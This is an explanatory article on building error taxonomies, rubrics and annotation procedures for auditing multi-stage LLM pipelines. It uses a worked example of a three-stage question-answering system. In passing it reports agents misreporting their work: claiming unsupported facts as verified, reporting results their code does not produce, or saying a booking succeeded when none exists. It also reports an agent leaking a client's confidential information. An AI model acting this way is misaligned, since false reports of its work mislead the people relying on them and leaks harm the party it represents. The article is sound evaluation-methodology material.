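# Error taxonomies and manual annotation for auditing multi-stage LLM pipelines

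## What a stage-by-stage error audit is

A stage-by-stage error audit is a way to find which part of an AI system causes its mistakes. A few people read records of the system's runs, label the errors by written rules, and count the labels for each part. Researchers audited a question-answering system this way in 2003, and developers now use the method on systems that pass work through several language-model steps. Ng (2022) teaches it as "error analysis by parts" in *Machine Learning Yearning*, with examples from image recognition and self-driving cars.

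### Pipelines, stages and traces

A pipeline is a system in which the output of one step becomes the input of the next. In an LLM pipeline, a language model does at least some of the steps. A stage is a step with its own input, output and purpose.

A hypothetical pipeline answers questions about companies in three stages. The retrieval stage searches a document collection and returns five documents. The extraction stage produces a list of facts from them, and the writing stage, which receives only that list, turns it into a short report. The developers run the pipeline on 200 questions, compare each report with a known answer, and find 60 reports wrong. Real multi-stage systems like this are common. *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 2*, a letter by Andrew Ng, describes a research agent that writes search queries, calls a search service, picks the promising sources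 and drafts a report. An error in any of these four steps could lead to a poor report.

The invented system's score of 70 percent would be the same whether retrieval had missed the right document 60 times, extraction had misread it 60 times, or the writing stage had garbled 60 good lists. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that most tests of agents that carry out whole research projects have this problem, because their endpoint scores can be used to rank systems but not to diagnose their failures.

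Later stages make errors even harder to trace because they change what they receive. A stage may pass on an upstream error, correct it, or replace it with a different one. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, measured this in systems where language models review their own or one another's answers to mathematics and science questions. When a model changed the answer it was reviewing, the new answer was wrong in 53 to 94 percent of cases, depending on the model, the benchmark and the method. Those percentages may not apply to a pipeline that retrieves and writes, but the difficulty does, because the error in the final output need not resemble the original error.

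A run can also produce a correct result when one of its stages has failed. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) labelled 2,790 runs of agents that search for evidence and compile answers. They found at least one error in 97.3 percent of the failed runs and 36.9 percent of the successful ones. In one successful run, the agent had to identify an essay by a historian who gave seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad. A helper agent reported a matching historian, although no recorded search supported the count of seven talks. The main agent repeated the claim as verified and still gave the correct essay title.

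To locate an error, an auditor needs the trace, which is the stored record of one run, including every intermediate output and every call to an outside tool. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trace from the outcome, which is the state of things when the run ends. A booking agent's trace can end with a message that the flight is booked when the database holds no reservation. The record should also include files because, as Fei and colleagues point out, an agent may report a result that its own code does not produce, and an auditor can't detect this from the report alone. *OpenClawBench* (2026) applies the same principle to its own labelling pipeline, keeping the raw output of its stages so that an error can be traced to one of them.

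### The steps of an audit

The auditors begin by selecting traces. In the invented system, they can take all 60 failures. In a busier system, they have to select a subset, and Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, suggest working with roughly 100 varied traces.

Someone also has to confirm that the failures are real. In *MemTrace* (2026), a study of memory systems for language models, annotators reviewed cases marked as errors and confirmed 160 as faults of the systems. Another 67 were annotation errors, and 3 were mistakes by the language model that graded the answers, so about three in ten of these cases were not evidence of system faults. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 initially scored 42 percent on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found faults in the evaluation, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected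 96.124991. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness around the model, the score rose to 95 percent. The 60 wrong reports in the example are failures that such a check confirmed.

Next, the auditors define the error taxonomy, the set of named categories that annotators may assign, often grouped under broader headings. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), for example, has one heading for retrieval, with separate categories for failures to handle, integrate and verify information, and another for generation. A rubric, or codebook, adds the rules for deciding whether a category applies, including rules on what not to count as an error. Wang and colleagues, for instance, did not count a failed search, a tentative guess or a mistake from which the agent recovered as an error in itself.

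The categories should come from the traces. Husain (2026), in *Automating Error Analysis*, calls it a common mistake to write the rubric before looking at any data. In *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), three annotators instead began by reading failed runs step by step and noting in free text what had gone wrong, a practice called open coding. They merged the notes into nine categories, froze the definitions, then labelled the remaining traces and went back over the earlier ones.

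The panel is the group of annotators, usually two to six people. They work separately at first, because agreement between people who have already conferred is hard to interpret. *MemTrace* assigned three annotators to each memory system, and they did not communicate during the first round. A majority vote then settled most disagreements, and the annotators discussed the rest. Resolving differences into one final label is called adjudication.

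Some practitioners, such as Husain and Shankar, would ideally have a single domain expert, a "benevolent dictator", write the notes instead of a panel. That is cheaper and quicker, and it may be enough for a team deciding what to fix next week, but the team cannot tell whether a second expert would have seen the same errors. Barke and colleagues' annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on an average trace, and 62.5 hours on all 170 traces. Shorter traces did not save much time, since traces in a group with a median of 10 steps took 22 minutes each, compared with 20 minutes in a group with a median of 36 steps. At about 22 minutes per trace, the 60 failures in the example would take one annotator 22 hours and a panel of three a total of 66 hours.

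Once every trace has its final label, the auditors count the labels by stage and category. They follow rules about matters such as whether one trace can contribute several errors. The developers then choose what to fix.

### One wrong report, read from the start

In one of the 60 failures, the question was how many people a manufacturer employed at the end of 2023. The correct answer is 4,610, but the report gives 4,120.

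An annotator opens the trace at the retrieval stage and checks whether its output was sound. It was, because the five documents include the manufacturer's annual report for 2023, with a table that shows 4,610 employees for 2023 and 4,120 for 2022. The extraction stage then produced a list with two relevant lines, "employees at end of 2023: 4,120" and "workforce grew 12 percent in 2023". The first line gives the 2022 figure as the 2023 figure. The writing stage accurately restated both lines in a sentence saying that the company employed 4,120 people at the end of 2023 after growing by 12 percent. That sentence is false because of the error in the list.

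The annotator therefore records one error at the extraction stage, in a category such as "value taken from the wrong period", and cites the table and the faulty line as evidence. The writing stage gets no label because its false sentence is the result of a cascade, a chain in which an error at one stage causes errors at later ones. Ng reasons the same way about a program that looks for Siamese cats in photographs. One part finds the cat and crops the picture around it, and another names the breed. If the first part crops the picture to a pile of rocks, the second is right to report no Siamese cat, and the error belongs to the first. Cascades are also why Husain and Shankar advise beginners to note the first failure in a trace. An annotator who started from the finished report might blame the writing stage for the wrong number.

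The label depends on the intermediate outputs, not only on the final sentence. Suppose retrieval had missed the annual report and returned only a news article that misstated the 2023 figure as 4,120. The system would have written the same sentence, but the correct label would have been a retrieval error.

Other traces are open to dispute. If the list had also contained the line "employees at end of 2022: 4,120", the writing stage's input would have been contradictory, with the same headcount in both years but growth of 12 percent. Two careful annotators could disagree about whether the writing stage made an error by ignoring the contradiction. Ng describes a similar case, in which a photograph is badly cropped but a skilled person could still recognise the cat, and proposes replacing the crop with a hand-drawn one and running the second part again. The equivalent test for the manufacturer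 would be to rerun the writing stage on a corrected list.

### How an audit differs from other evaluations

A benchmark score measures how often the system succeeds, and developers need that figure early. *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1*, the letter before the one on research agents, puts measurement first, as the basis for testing changes, and error analysis second, to choose which changes to test.

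An automatic test checks a condition that somebody thought of in advance. For the invented pipeline, a sensible test would check that every number in a report appears in one of the retrieved documents. The report on the manufacturer would pass this test even though 4,120 is the wrong figure, because that number appears in the annual report, in the column next to the correct figure.

Preference ratings show which of two outputs people like better. A reader who does not know the true headcount has little reason to rate the report lower for an incorrect figure. Some readers do complain, but Anthropic notes that users rarely explain why something failed, so developers still have to find the cause.

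An audit is meant to find where and how a run went wrong. In a comparison of methods, Anthropic describes manual reading of transcripts (also called traces) as slow, uneven in coverage and usually qualitative. The sample, rubric and panel are meant to produce usable counts from that reading. The problems it finds are often mundane. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, had instructed agents to call a tool on every turn, but its transcript analysis showed that two of them did so less than half the time. A success rate would have reflected any resulting damage but would not have identified the cause.

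An audit has to judge the path an agent took, which is in tension with ordinary testing advice. Anthropic recommends grading an agent's output rather than its path, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. The audit's rubric must therefore separate faulty steps from merely unexpected ones, or the audit will count many harmless steps as errors.

### What a reader has to accept

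The counts justify repairing one stage before another only if the labels are consistent, the labels are correct, and the counts point to the repair that would help most. Each condition can fail even when the one before it holds.

Consistency is the easiest to check. Auditors measure inter-annotator agreement, which is how far people working independently give the same labels to the same traces. They usually use kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Barke and colleagues report a kappa of 0.89 on 30 traces. Fei and colleagues reached 0.85 after five rounds of labelling, during which they revised the categories. Their annotators were experts who had refined the definitions together, so newcomers using the same rubric might well agree less. The experts also agreed more on some categories than on others, and the study treats categories that require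 judgement about an agent's reasoning as less certain than those that annotators can support with a file or log line.

People can also agree on a wrong label, particularly if they learned from the same rubric. Barke and colleagues re-examined labeled traces from an earlier dataset. In one trace, the label marked a failure from which the system had recovered by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. The run became unrecoverable only later, when an agent invented a file path. The labels differ partly because Barke and colleagues were looking for the first failure that the system never recovers from. Still, a developer who worked from the earlier label would have fixed a step that did not cause the run to fail.

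Auditors most often take for granted that error counts show where to focus repairs. In a hypothetical example, Ng traces 90 of 100 misclassified photographs to the cat detector and concludes that developers can safely put more of their effort there. More recent papers give reasons for caution. *Mr.LHDR* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, sorts 17,409 failed checks by type but cautions that the resulting distribution describes the make-up of the failures, not failure rates or causal effects. *SETA* (2026), which attributes faults statistically in multi-component systems, warns that blaming the first component to fail may mislead. Wang and colleagues found that evidence gaps were the most frequent type of error in their corpus, yet runs with such gaps were less likely to fail than runs with any of several rarer types, including missed checks and searches confined to the wrong candidates.

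The same doubt applies to the invented pipeline. Fixing the extraction stage produces a correct report only if the writing stage would have handled a correct list properly. An auditor cannot tell how often it would have from the traces where extraction failed, because the writing stage never received a correct list in those runs.

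## How error categories are chosen and written down

Software engineers classified errors by written rules long before large language models existed. *Orthogonal Defect Classification* (Chillarege, Bhandari and colleagues, 1992) explains how a scheme developed at IBM uses the defects that programmers repair to find weak stages of software development, much as a stage-by-stage audit does for an LLM pipeline.

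### Classifying the repair

In the IBM scheme, the programmer who corrects a defect also chooses its type, based on the correction. An "assignment" defect requires changing a few lines of code, such as those that set a starting value. A "function" defect affects a significant capability and should require a formal design change. The other six types are interface, checking, timing, algorithm, build and documentation. Classification added at most about four minutes of work per defect.

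Chillarege and colleagues wanted the defect types to be orthogonal, so that each defect fits only one. The types also had to be consistent across phases, so a function defect is the same thing whether a reviewer finds it in a design document or a tester finds it in the finished program. They had to be uniform across products so that projects could learn from one another. Together, they had to cover everything engineers wanted to draw conclusions about, which nobody can guarantee in advance. The first pilot settled on five types after a few attempts. Later work raised the number to eight, partly because the first program ran nothing concurrently and so had no timing defects.

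Chillarege and colleagues have programmers classify a defect by the repair they have just completed, rather than by the stage at which they think it entered. They objected that naming the stage would be conjecture, and that such questions make "good opinion surveys" but do not measure the process. A table then links defect types to stages, for example function defects to high-level design and timing defects to low-level design. Each organisation has to calibrate the expected counts for its own process.

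They piloted this on a component whose development had gone badly. By the last period, which roughly matched system testing, function defects made up almost half of all defects. They took this as a reason to review the design again instead of testing harder. They already knew the component's history, so the pilot shows only that the counts fit a known diagnosis.

*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) applies the scheme to human-written and AI-generated code because labeling defects by how they are fixed makes them comparable across programming languages.

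*Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), an industrial study, provides a rough test of IBM's objection to asking about origins. A senior manager who had taken no part in the original classification relabelled 55 defects blind. The manager agreed with 85 percent of the original labels for type of failure (kappa 0.84) and 80 percent of those for origin (kappa 0.76). Origin was slightly harder to label, with about three more disagreements. In a separate review of 71 defects, the corrections most often moved a defect between neighbouring origins, such as back-end code and the database.

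### When there is no fix to inspect

Auditors of LLM pipelines usually label errors before anyone has fixed them, because the audit is meant to help developers decide what to fix. Records of past failures often don't include the fix either. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) classified failures in systems where language models plan, call tools and revise their own work. They inspected 50 failures from GitHub and found a visible fix for 17. Seven of those 17 were faults in the agent's own behaviour, but developers fixed three of the seven by changing the configuration, framework or documentation.

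A repair to a language-model stage can also be less informative about the error than a repair to ordinary code. Adding "check the year of every figure" to the extraction prompt describes the error, but switching to a stronger model may remove a dozen unrelated kinds of error at once without showing what any of them were.

Unlike IBM's programmers, the annotator has a stored input and output for every stage. In the manufacturer example, the annotator can locate the error with very little guesswork by comparing the annual report with the extraction stage's list. Instead of the repair, the annotator can label the smallest edit that would correct the stage's output, such as replacing a value, adding a missing fact or deleting an unsupported line. This keeps IBM's idea of labelling something observable, but it doesn't show which change to the prompt or the model would produce the corrected output.

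The stage of an error can be easier or harder to judge from such evidence than its type. Two people independently labelled 150 of Li and colleagues' GitHub failures and reached a kappa of 0.69 on stage and 0.65 on type. For 80 failures taken from research papers, kappa was 0.61 on stage and 0.72 on type. These stages are broad phases, such as planning and execution, so agreement on stage could be higher in a pipeline where each stage has its own recorded output.

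### Categories before or after reading

Husain objects to writing a rubric before looking at data because developers need to know which errors actually occur. Husain and Shankar recommend that a person annotate at least 30 traces with free-text notes before considering any suggestions from an AI agent. The person then groups similar notes into categories, a step called axial coding, and continues until new traces stop revealing failure modes or changing existing ones. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* gives a similar reason for starting with open coding: researchers' intuition and earlier literature can bias a taxonomy and leave gaps in it. In that study, however, language models did much of the coding.

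Li and colleagues found large gaps of this kind. They drew their first categories from 397 failures described in research papers, then tried them on 1,196 failures from GitHub. Badly formatted input accounted for 65 of the GitHub failures and none of those in the papers, so a team that took its categories from the papers alone would have had no examples of this fairly common problem. Failures of external tools and services made up 26.3 percent of the GitHub cases and 2.8 percent of the literature cases, while planning failures made up 0.7 percent of the GitHub cases and 8.1 percent of the literature cases. People may report different things in papers and in bug reports, so these figures are not rates for deployed systems.

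Categories are kept fixed partly for the reason IBM gave for uniformity. Developers who audit a pipeline before and after a change need "wrong period" to mean the same thing both times. Fixed rules also make it harder for annotators to redefine errors to suit a result. Suppose a team has spent a month improving the extraction stage. If its annotators then start accepting a headcount from six months earlier as close enough, the error count will fall even if the stage is no better.

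*How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of analysis, and the distinction explains much of this dispute. Quantitative content analysis starts with a codebook and measures how often each category occurs, while exploratory analysis produces the codebook by finding out what the categories are. An error audit needs both, and the difficulty comes from trying to do them at once on the same traces.

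Annotators' standards can also change while they work. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners grade a language model's attempts to pick out up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets. The practitioners had up to 40 minutes to grade outputs and settle on a set of automatic tests. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and also reinterpreted their existing ones. Two participants at first failed any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns.

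People need criteria to grade outputs, but they also have to grade some outputs to work out their criteria. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift". One participant twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Another thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Shankar and colleagues doubted that participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time, because they were adapting their criteria to whatever the model produced. The study was small, and its participants graded single outputs in one short session, so it gives no estimate of how much a panel's criteria would drift with a written rubric.

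Criteria drift is a reason to read traces before writing rules, and to stop changing the rules before counting errors. A panel that relaxes its standard halfway through will find fewer errors in the second half. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) measures this drift in ratings of research ideas. People rated control ideas in two waves, and the change in those ratings showed how far their standards had moved. An audit team could do something similar by slipping a few old traces into each new batch.

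### Open coding first, then a frozen rubric

The usual compromise is to code one sample of traces openly, freeze the resulting rubric and count errors only on fresh traces.

Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) followed this sequence in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, although they labelled kinds of reasoning in programming tasks rather than errors. They developed six categories on 48 traces, chosen to cover short, medium and long ones and split evenly between correct and incorrect solutions. Three annotators then labelled 92 segments from eight new traces and reached a kappa of 0.79. After clarifying the rules for boundary cases, two of the annotators applied the frozen rubric to 3,943 segments from another 104 traces. They found no need for a seventh category, but they agreed on 68.6 percent of segments, with a kappa of only 0.57.

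The two figures come from different versions of kappa and different numbers of annotators, so the exact size of the drop means little. But if the team had stopped after eight traces, it would have overrated its rubric.

Huang and colleagues also hid from the annotators which solutions were correct. Annotators who read only failed runs already know the outcome, but an audit team can still hide which version of the pipeline produced each trace. This makes it harder for annotators to interpret a category in a way that favors the result they hope for.

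Research teams use different rules to decide when to freeze a rubric. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), a study of code repairs by agents, froze its rubric after two consecutive batches of 50 traces produced no new codes. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) used agreement between annotators instead. A rubric can easily pass one test and fail the other, because the first checks whether the list of codes is complete and the second checks whether the definitions are clear.

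The 60 failures in the invented pipeline are too few for the first rule. Its auditors might read 20 for open coding, freeze the rubric and label the other 40, accepting that some rare errors will turn up late. They can record these as "other" and decide at the end whether to add a category. If they add one, they must recheck the traces they have already labelled, as Li and colleagues did whenever they added, merged or split categories.

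Later revisions need the same separation. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) diagnosed faulty codebook entries on one set of documents and tested the revised entries on another. Results on the second set did not influence which entries were revised or how they were worded, so the test documents played no part in writing the rules.

### One rubric entry in full

A category name on its own leaves too much to the annotator. The codebook in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* gives each category an identifier, name, description, application criteria, exclusion criteria and examples. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) adds notes that contrast each category with those most easily confused with it. An entry for the error in the manufacturer's report could look like this:

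| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Name | Value taken from the wrong period (extraction stage) |
| Definition | The list gives a value for one period, but the source document gives that value for a different period. |
| Apply when | The annotator can cite both the passage in a retrieved document and the line in the list that assigns its value to another date or period. |
| Do not apply when | The document itself has the wrong period. The list omits the period (use "missing qualifier"). No retrieved document contains the value (use "unsupported value"). |
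| Clear example | A table shows 4,120 employees for 2022 and 4,610 for 2023. The list reads "employees at end of 2023: 4,120". |
| Borderline case | A company reports 900 employees on 30 June 2023, the end of its financial year. The list reads "employees at end of 2023: 900". Apply the category, because a reader would take the line to mean December. |
| Nearest neighbour and tie-break | "Wrong quantity" covers cases such as average headcount in place of year-end headcount. If both the period and the quantity are wrong, record both and make "wrong quantity" the primary label. |

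The first exclusion covers cases such as the news article that misstated the 2023 figure, which count as retrieval errors. Another team could reasonably choose the opposite borderline rule, but the rule exists so that two annotators will label the same case the same way.

The example in the entry is meant to illustrate the definition, not replace it. *Coding linguistic elements in clinical interactions*, a guide to analysing medical conversations, explains the trade-off between these two uses of examples. If a list of examples defines the category, coders have little to interpret, but the list must be complete and they may miss anything not on it. If examples only illustrate a general rule, coders can handle unusual cases but need more training.

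*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) shows how much the text of an entry can matter. The category was "Compositional Collapse", in which a model notices a required part of a mathematics problem and then drops or misapplies it. Two groups of native speakers, each with one person per language, worked from the same short definition and example. They agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.659 on 121 answers. Neither group's kappa exceeded 0.094 with the study's automated inspector, a language model that had its own longer instructions.

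Beesetty then gave the same model the human instructions word for word. On the 106 answers that the model gave a definite label, its agreement with the second group was 0.636, compared with 0.147 under the original instructions. The two sets of instructions differed in definition, example, answer format and other ways, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered most. The two human groups may also have agreed partly because the shared example led them to the same narrow reading.

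### How many categories, and how many labels

Chillarege and colleagues favoured a small number of classes because people can tell a few apart more reliably. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of people evaluating language-model answers, gives some support for this. Its evaluators tended to collapse many criteria into a few intuitive judgements and relied on surface cues such as length and the number of references.

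With too few categories, though, the counts don't help developers decide what to fix. Li and colleagues merged labels that described the same mechanism and split failures that looked alike but differed in cause, diagnostic signal or remedy. They kept a category only if it added diagnostic or engineering value. Under these rules, "wrong period" and "wrong quantity" should be separate categories if a developer would fix them differently, but could be merged if the same prompt change would fix both.

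Li and colleagues ended up with 65 types in 16 families. The 60 failures in the invented pipeline would average less than one per type, too few for meaningful comparisons between types. A small audit could define perhaps five to ten categories, or define finer ones and report totals for broader headings. Fewer options may also improve agreement, but probably not by much. On GitHub failures, Li and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of 0.71 when choosing among three sources of responsibility, compared with 0.65 for the 65 types.

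Another choice is whether a failure can have more than one label. IBM's categories were supposed to be mutually exclusive, but Beesetty found that 50.1 percent of 1,546 failed answers contained evidence for more than one. Nearly all the overlap was between Compositional Collapse and "Reasoning Drift", in which early steps are correct and a later one starts a chain of errors. The original procedure tested the categories in a fixed order and kept the first match. When Beesetty tried all six orders on the same evidence, the share of failures labelled Compositional Collapse ranged from 26.4 to 76.4 percent. Swapping two tests changed the most frequent category in 11 of the 12 models.

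A language model produced this evidence, and its judgements of Compositional Collapse did not match people's, so the 50 percent overlap may not hold for a human panel. But the problem with the order of tests would arise for any annotators whose categories overlap. A tie-break makes their labels consistent but does not make the resulting shares meaningful. The specimen entry therefore asks annotators to record both errors and mark one as primary. The team can then report how many failures involve each category, which does not depend on the tie-break, and use primary labels where totals must add up to 100 percent.

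Severity belongs in a separate field. IBM rated a defect's effect on a severity scale of 1 to 4 and used other labels to indicate its cause. An extraction error that changes a headcount by 12 percent and one that turns a profit into a loss may have the same cause, but a team that put severity into its category names would count them as different problems. Annotators may also find it harder to agree on severity than on category. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared its author's labels with a second set and found that they matched for 83 percent of defects on category and 72 percent on severity. This evidence is weak because the sample had 18 defects, the gap comes to two of them, and a panel of four language models produced the second set.

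Almost every rubric also needs an "other" class. Without one, annotators must force an unfamiliar error into the nearest category, and the auditors never learn that the list was incomplete. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* requires anyone who uses the class to describe the failure that the existing categories miss. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* treated repeated use of "other" by several coders as evidence of a missing category and added new codes. An "other" class meets IBM's requirement for complete coverage only nominally, so heavy use of it suggests that the rubric needs work.

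Cases that the annotator cannot decide should have their own label. Li and colleagues have general codes for failures where responsibility is clear but the evidence does not support a specific type, and 77 of their GitHub failures received the general code for causes outside the agent. More detailed logs might resolve such cases, but a new category would not. People also differ in how readily they admit doubt. Beesetty's first group of reviewers never chose "not sure" in 179 judgements, while the second group chose "unclear" for 21 of 142.

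### Whether categories transfer to other systems

Published categories don't work everywhere, so a team can't always skip most of this effort. Li and colleagues matched the 65 types in their own taxonomy to MAST, a set of 14 failure modes that Cemri and colleagues derived from traces of systems with several cooperating agents. Of the failures from GitHub, 63 percent belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST, as did 67 percent of those from the literature.

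They also read 50 randomly chosen GitHub failures one by one and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them. Matching by type had given 33 for the same sample, and the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 failures. Whether a category fits is therefore a matter of judgement, and the people judging here were also proposing the rival taxonomy.

Much of the gap comes from scope. Li and colleagues included faults in outside services, input formats and infrastructure, while MAST focuses on task specification, coordination between agents and verification. Every MAST mode matched at least one of Li and colleagues' types, but MAST divides coordination failures more finely. A team whose agents fail mostly through miscommunication might learn more from MAST, even though it is the smaller taxonomy.

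In an easier test, Li and colleagues froze their own taxonomy and applied it to 69 failures from 12 later studies. All but one, a case of "context collapse", fitted an existing type. This is encouraging, but the 65 types include the general codes, which makes a fit easier. The new cases also came from research papers, the same kind of source used for the first draft of the taxonomy.

Adding more error types may not make a taxonomy transfer to a new setting. In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) studied agents that act for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. Each agent has documents, tools and instructions that the others cannot see. The researchers derived 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs, in four categories: discovering and delegating to other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims,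 and conduct towards the party the agent represents.

Taxonomies such as MAST assume that the agents share a goal, so they treat withholding information from another agent as an error. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that withholding is correct when a negotiator is protecting a client's price limit, but a failure when a compliance agent is covering up an incident. In one test, a client and a vendor agreed on a $24,000 credit after a service failure, and their filings passed all ten checks on the outcome. The vendor's agent still received 4 out of 10 for conduct because it had disclosed confidential information about the cause of the failure.

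Some modes also depend on evidence that an ordinary conversation record lacks. For example, an agent may report that nobody provided a document when another agent has it. An annotator needs logs of what each agent did and could see to label this as a mistake or a deception. Shekkizhar and colleagues tagged much of their corpus automatically, with people checking as much as they could, and they acknowledge that they may have missed failures. They make claims about which failures occur, but not about how often they occur.

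The stages of a pipeline have different instructions. A writing stage that leaves out a fact from the extraction list has made an error if its prompt asks for every fact, but may not have made one if the prompt asks for the three most important. A rubric entry for "omitted fact" therefore has to refer to the stage's own instructions, and a team that borrows the entry from another pipeline has to check that the two stages' instructions match.

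## How errors are counted and assigned to stages

A failed run often contains several errors, so auditors need a rule for choosing which ones to count. Barke and colleagues' annotators marked 295 failures, nearly seven per run, in 44 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which one agent directs others that browse the web, read files and run code. They then chose one critical failure per run. The part of the system with the most failures could differ from the part with the most critical failures.

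### First errors, decisive errors and all errors

The first error in a trace is the earliest one that prevents a correct result. Counting only first errors suits a pipeline in which each stage depends on the one before it. An auditor who counts this way assumes that most later errors result from the first and would disappear if it were fixed.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a looser rule in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. They marked the earliest incorrect step in each of 2,518 agent runs, even if the agent later recovered from it. Agents still solved the task in 30.5 percent of the runs with such a step. In a failed run, this rule can select an error that the agent corrected before making the one that caused the failure.

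*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a decisive error as one whose correction would turn a failed run into a successful one. The paper uses this definition for Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures by systems of cooperating agents. If several errors in a run qualify, the target is the earliest. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) follows the same convention.

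After correcting a mistake, Zhang, Yin and colleagues have the later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If that means every later step goes right, correcting the earliest mistake always makes the run succeed, and the decisive error is just the earliest mistake. But developers who fix retrieval still have the old extraction and writing stages, so it is more useful for them to know whether the run would succeed if they reran those stages unchanged.

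On that reading, the first error may not be the decisive one. Suppose retrieval misses the manufacturer's annual report, but the extraction stage would have wrongly taken the 2022 headcount from it anyway. The retrieval error comes first, but correcting it would still leave the pipeline's final report wrong, so it is not decisive.

Annotators seldom test whether the correction they have in mind would have prevented the failure. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) judged from the trace alone which step had caused the failure. Who&When instructed its three annotators to choose the agent with the most serious mistake when several agents had made mistakes, even though that agent may not have made the earliest decisive error. They marked 15 to 30 percent of their labels as uncertain. Published labels of decisive errors are therefore mostly expert opinions about what would have happened if the error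 had been corrected.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) restarted coding agents from successive points in 47 failed runs, about 331 times per run, and recorded how often the restarts succeeded. An error can then be measured by how much it lowers the chance of success. Suppose the invented pipeline starts with a 70 percent chance of success on a question, which falls to 40 percent after poor retrieval, 10 percent after poor extraction and 0 percent after writing. The drops are 30, 30 and 10 points. Retrieval and extraction each account for 43 percent of the loss and writing for 14 percent, so no single error decided the outcome.

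Losses were often spread out like this. Four language models gave 162 first-mistake labels for the 47 runs, and 109 of those labels fell in runs where no single drop made up half of the loss. At 66 percent of the labelled steps, the chance of success did not fall. It also did not fall at 5 of the 10 tested steps that a human annotator had labelled. Ten labels are very few, and the runs came from only 21 coding tasks, all of which the agent sometimes solved. Still, the first visible mistake is clearly not always the point at which a run is lost.

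Rahman and colleagues likewise found no single turning point in about 43 percent of the failed runs. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) attributes failure in general to accumulated mistakes, because failed runs contain a higher proportion of incorrect steps. That evidence is weaker, since one early error that caused many later ones would produce the same pattern. Annotators need a label for failures without a single decisive error so that they are not forced to name one.

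The alternative is to count every error wherever it occurs, and *DCFA* (2026) gives the dataset TRAIL as an example. This suits a team that wants to know everything wrong with its outputs, but when one error causes others, each of them is counted too. Rahman and colleagues found that faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45.1 percent of 6,967 mistakes. A language model classified only 35 percent of the faulty actions as fresh errors, compared with 69 percent of reasoning errors. A developer who set priorities by total counts would spend much of the effort on symptoms.

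Annotators can record every error together with the earlier error that caused it, if there was one. This takes more reading, but it lets the team count either first errors or all errors from the same labels.

### Error share and stage failure rate

Suppose the annotators examine the invented pipeline's 60 failed runs and find that the first error occurred in retrieval in 24 runs, in extraction in 22 and in writing in 14. Assume for now that no stage failed in the 140 successful runs.

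| Stage | First errors | Error share | Runs with sound input | Stage failure rate | All errors | Success after a perfect repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 24 | 40.0% | 200 | 12.0% | 24 | 79.5% |
| Extraction | 22 | 36.7% | 176 | 12.5% | 22 | 80.0% |
| Writing | 14 | 23.3% | 154 | 9.1% | 38 | 77.0% |

A stage's error share is the fraction of all counted errors assigned to it. Retrieval has the largest error share, but it also had the most chances to fail. It could fail in all 200 runs, while extraction received sound documents in only 176 and writing received a sound list in only 154. The stage failure rate divides each stage's first errors by the number of runs in which it had a chance to fail. Extraction's failure rate is slightly higher than retrieval's.

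The last two columns need further assumptions. For "all errors", the assumption is that each retrieval failure also produces an unsupported claim in the report, which annotators label as a writing error. Writing then has the most errors, 14 + 24 = 38 out of 84. The same 60 failures can thus make any of the three stages look weakest.

The choice of denominator can matter far more than it does here. Wang and colleagues divided their traces into spans, each with one local goal, and labelled each span by the kind of work the agent was doing. Retrieval was the most common kind, but only 2.9 percent of retrieval spans contained an error, compared with 60.5 percent for decision-making and 51.8 percent for finalization. Some of the errors counted in late spans originated in earlier ones, because the annotators also marked spans that merely relied on an earlier false claim. The denominators also include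 spans that began with bad information, so these percentages are not quite stage failure rates.

### What repairing a stage could gain

If stages fail independently, the pipeline's success rate is the product of the stages' success rates:

0.880 × 0.875 × 0.909 = 0.700

Repairing a stage perfectly changes its factor to 1. Perfect retrieval would raise success to 0.875 × 0.909 = 79.5 percent, perfect extraction to 0.880 × 0.909 = 80.0 percent, and perfect writing to 0.880 × 0.875 = 77.0 percent. These are upper limits, since real repairs leave some errors and may cause new ones.

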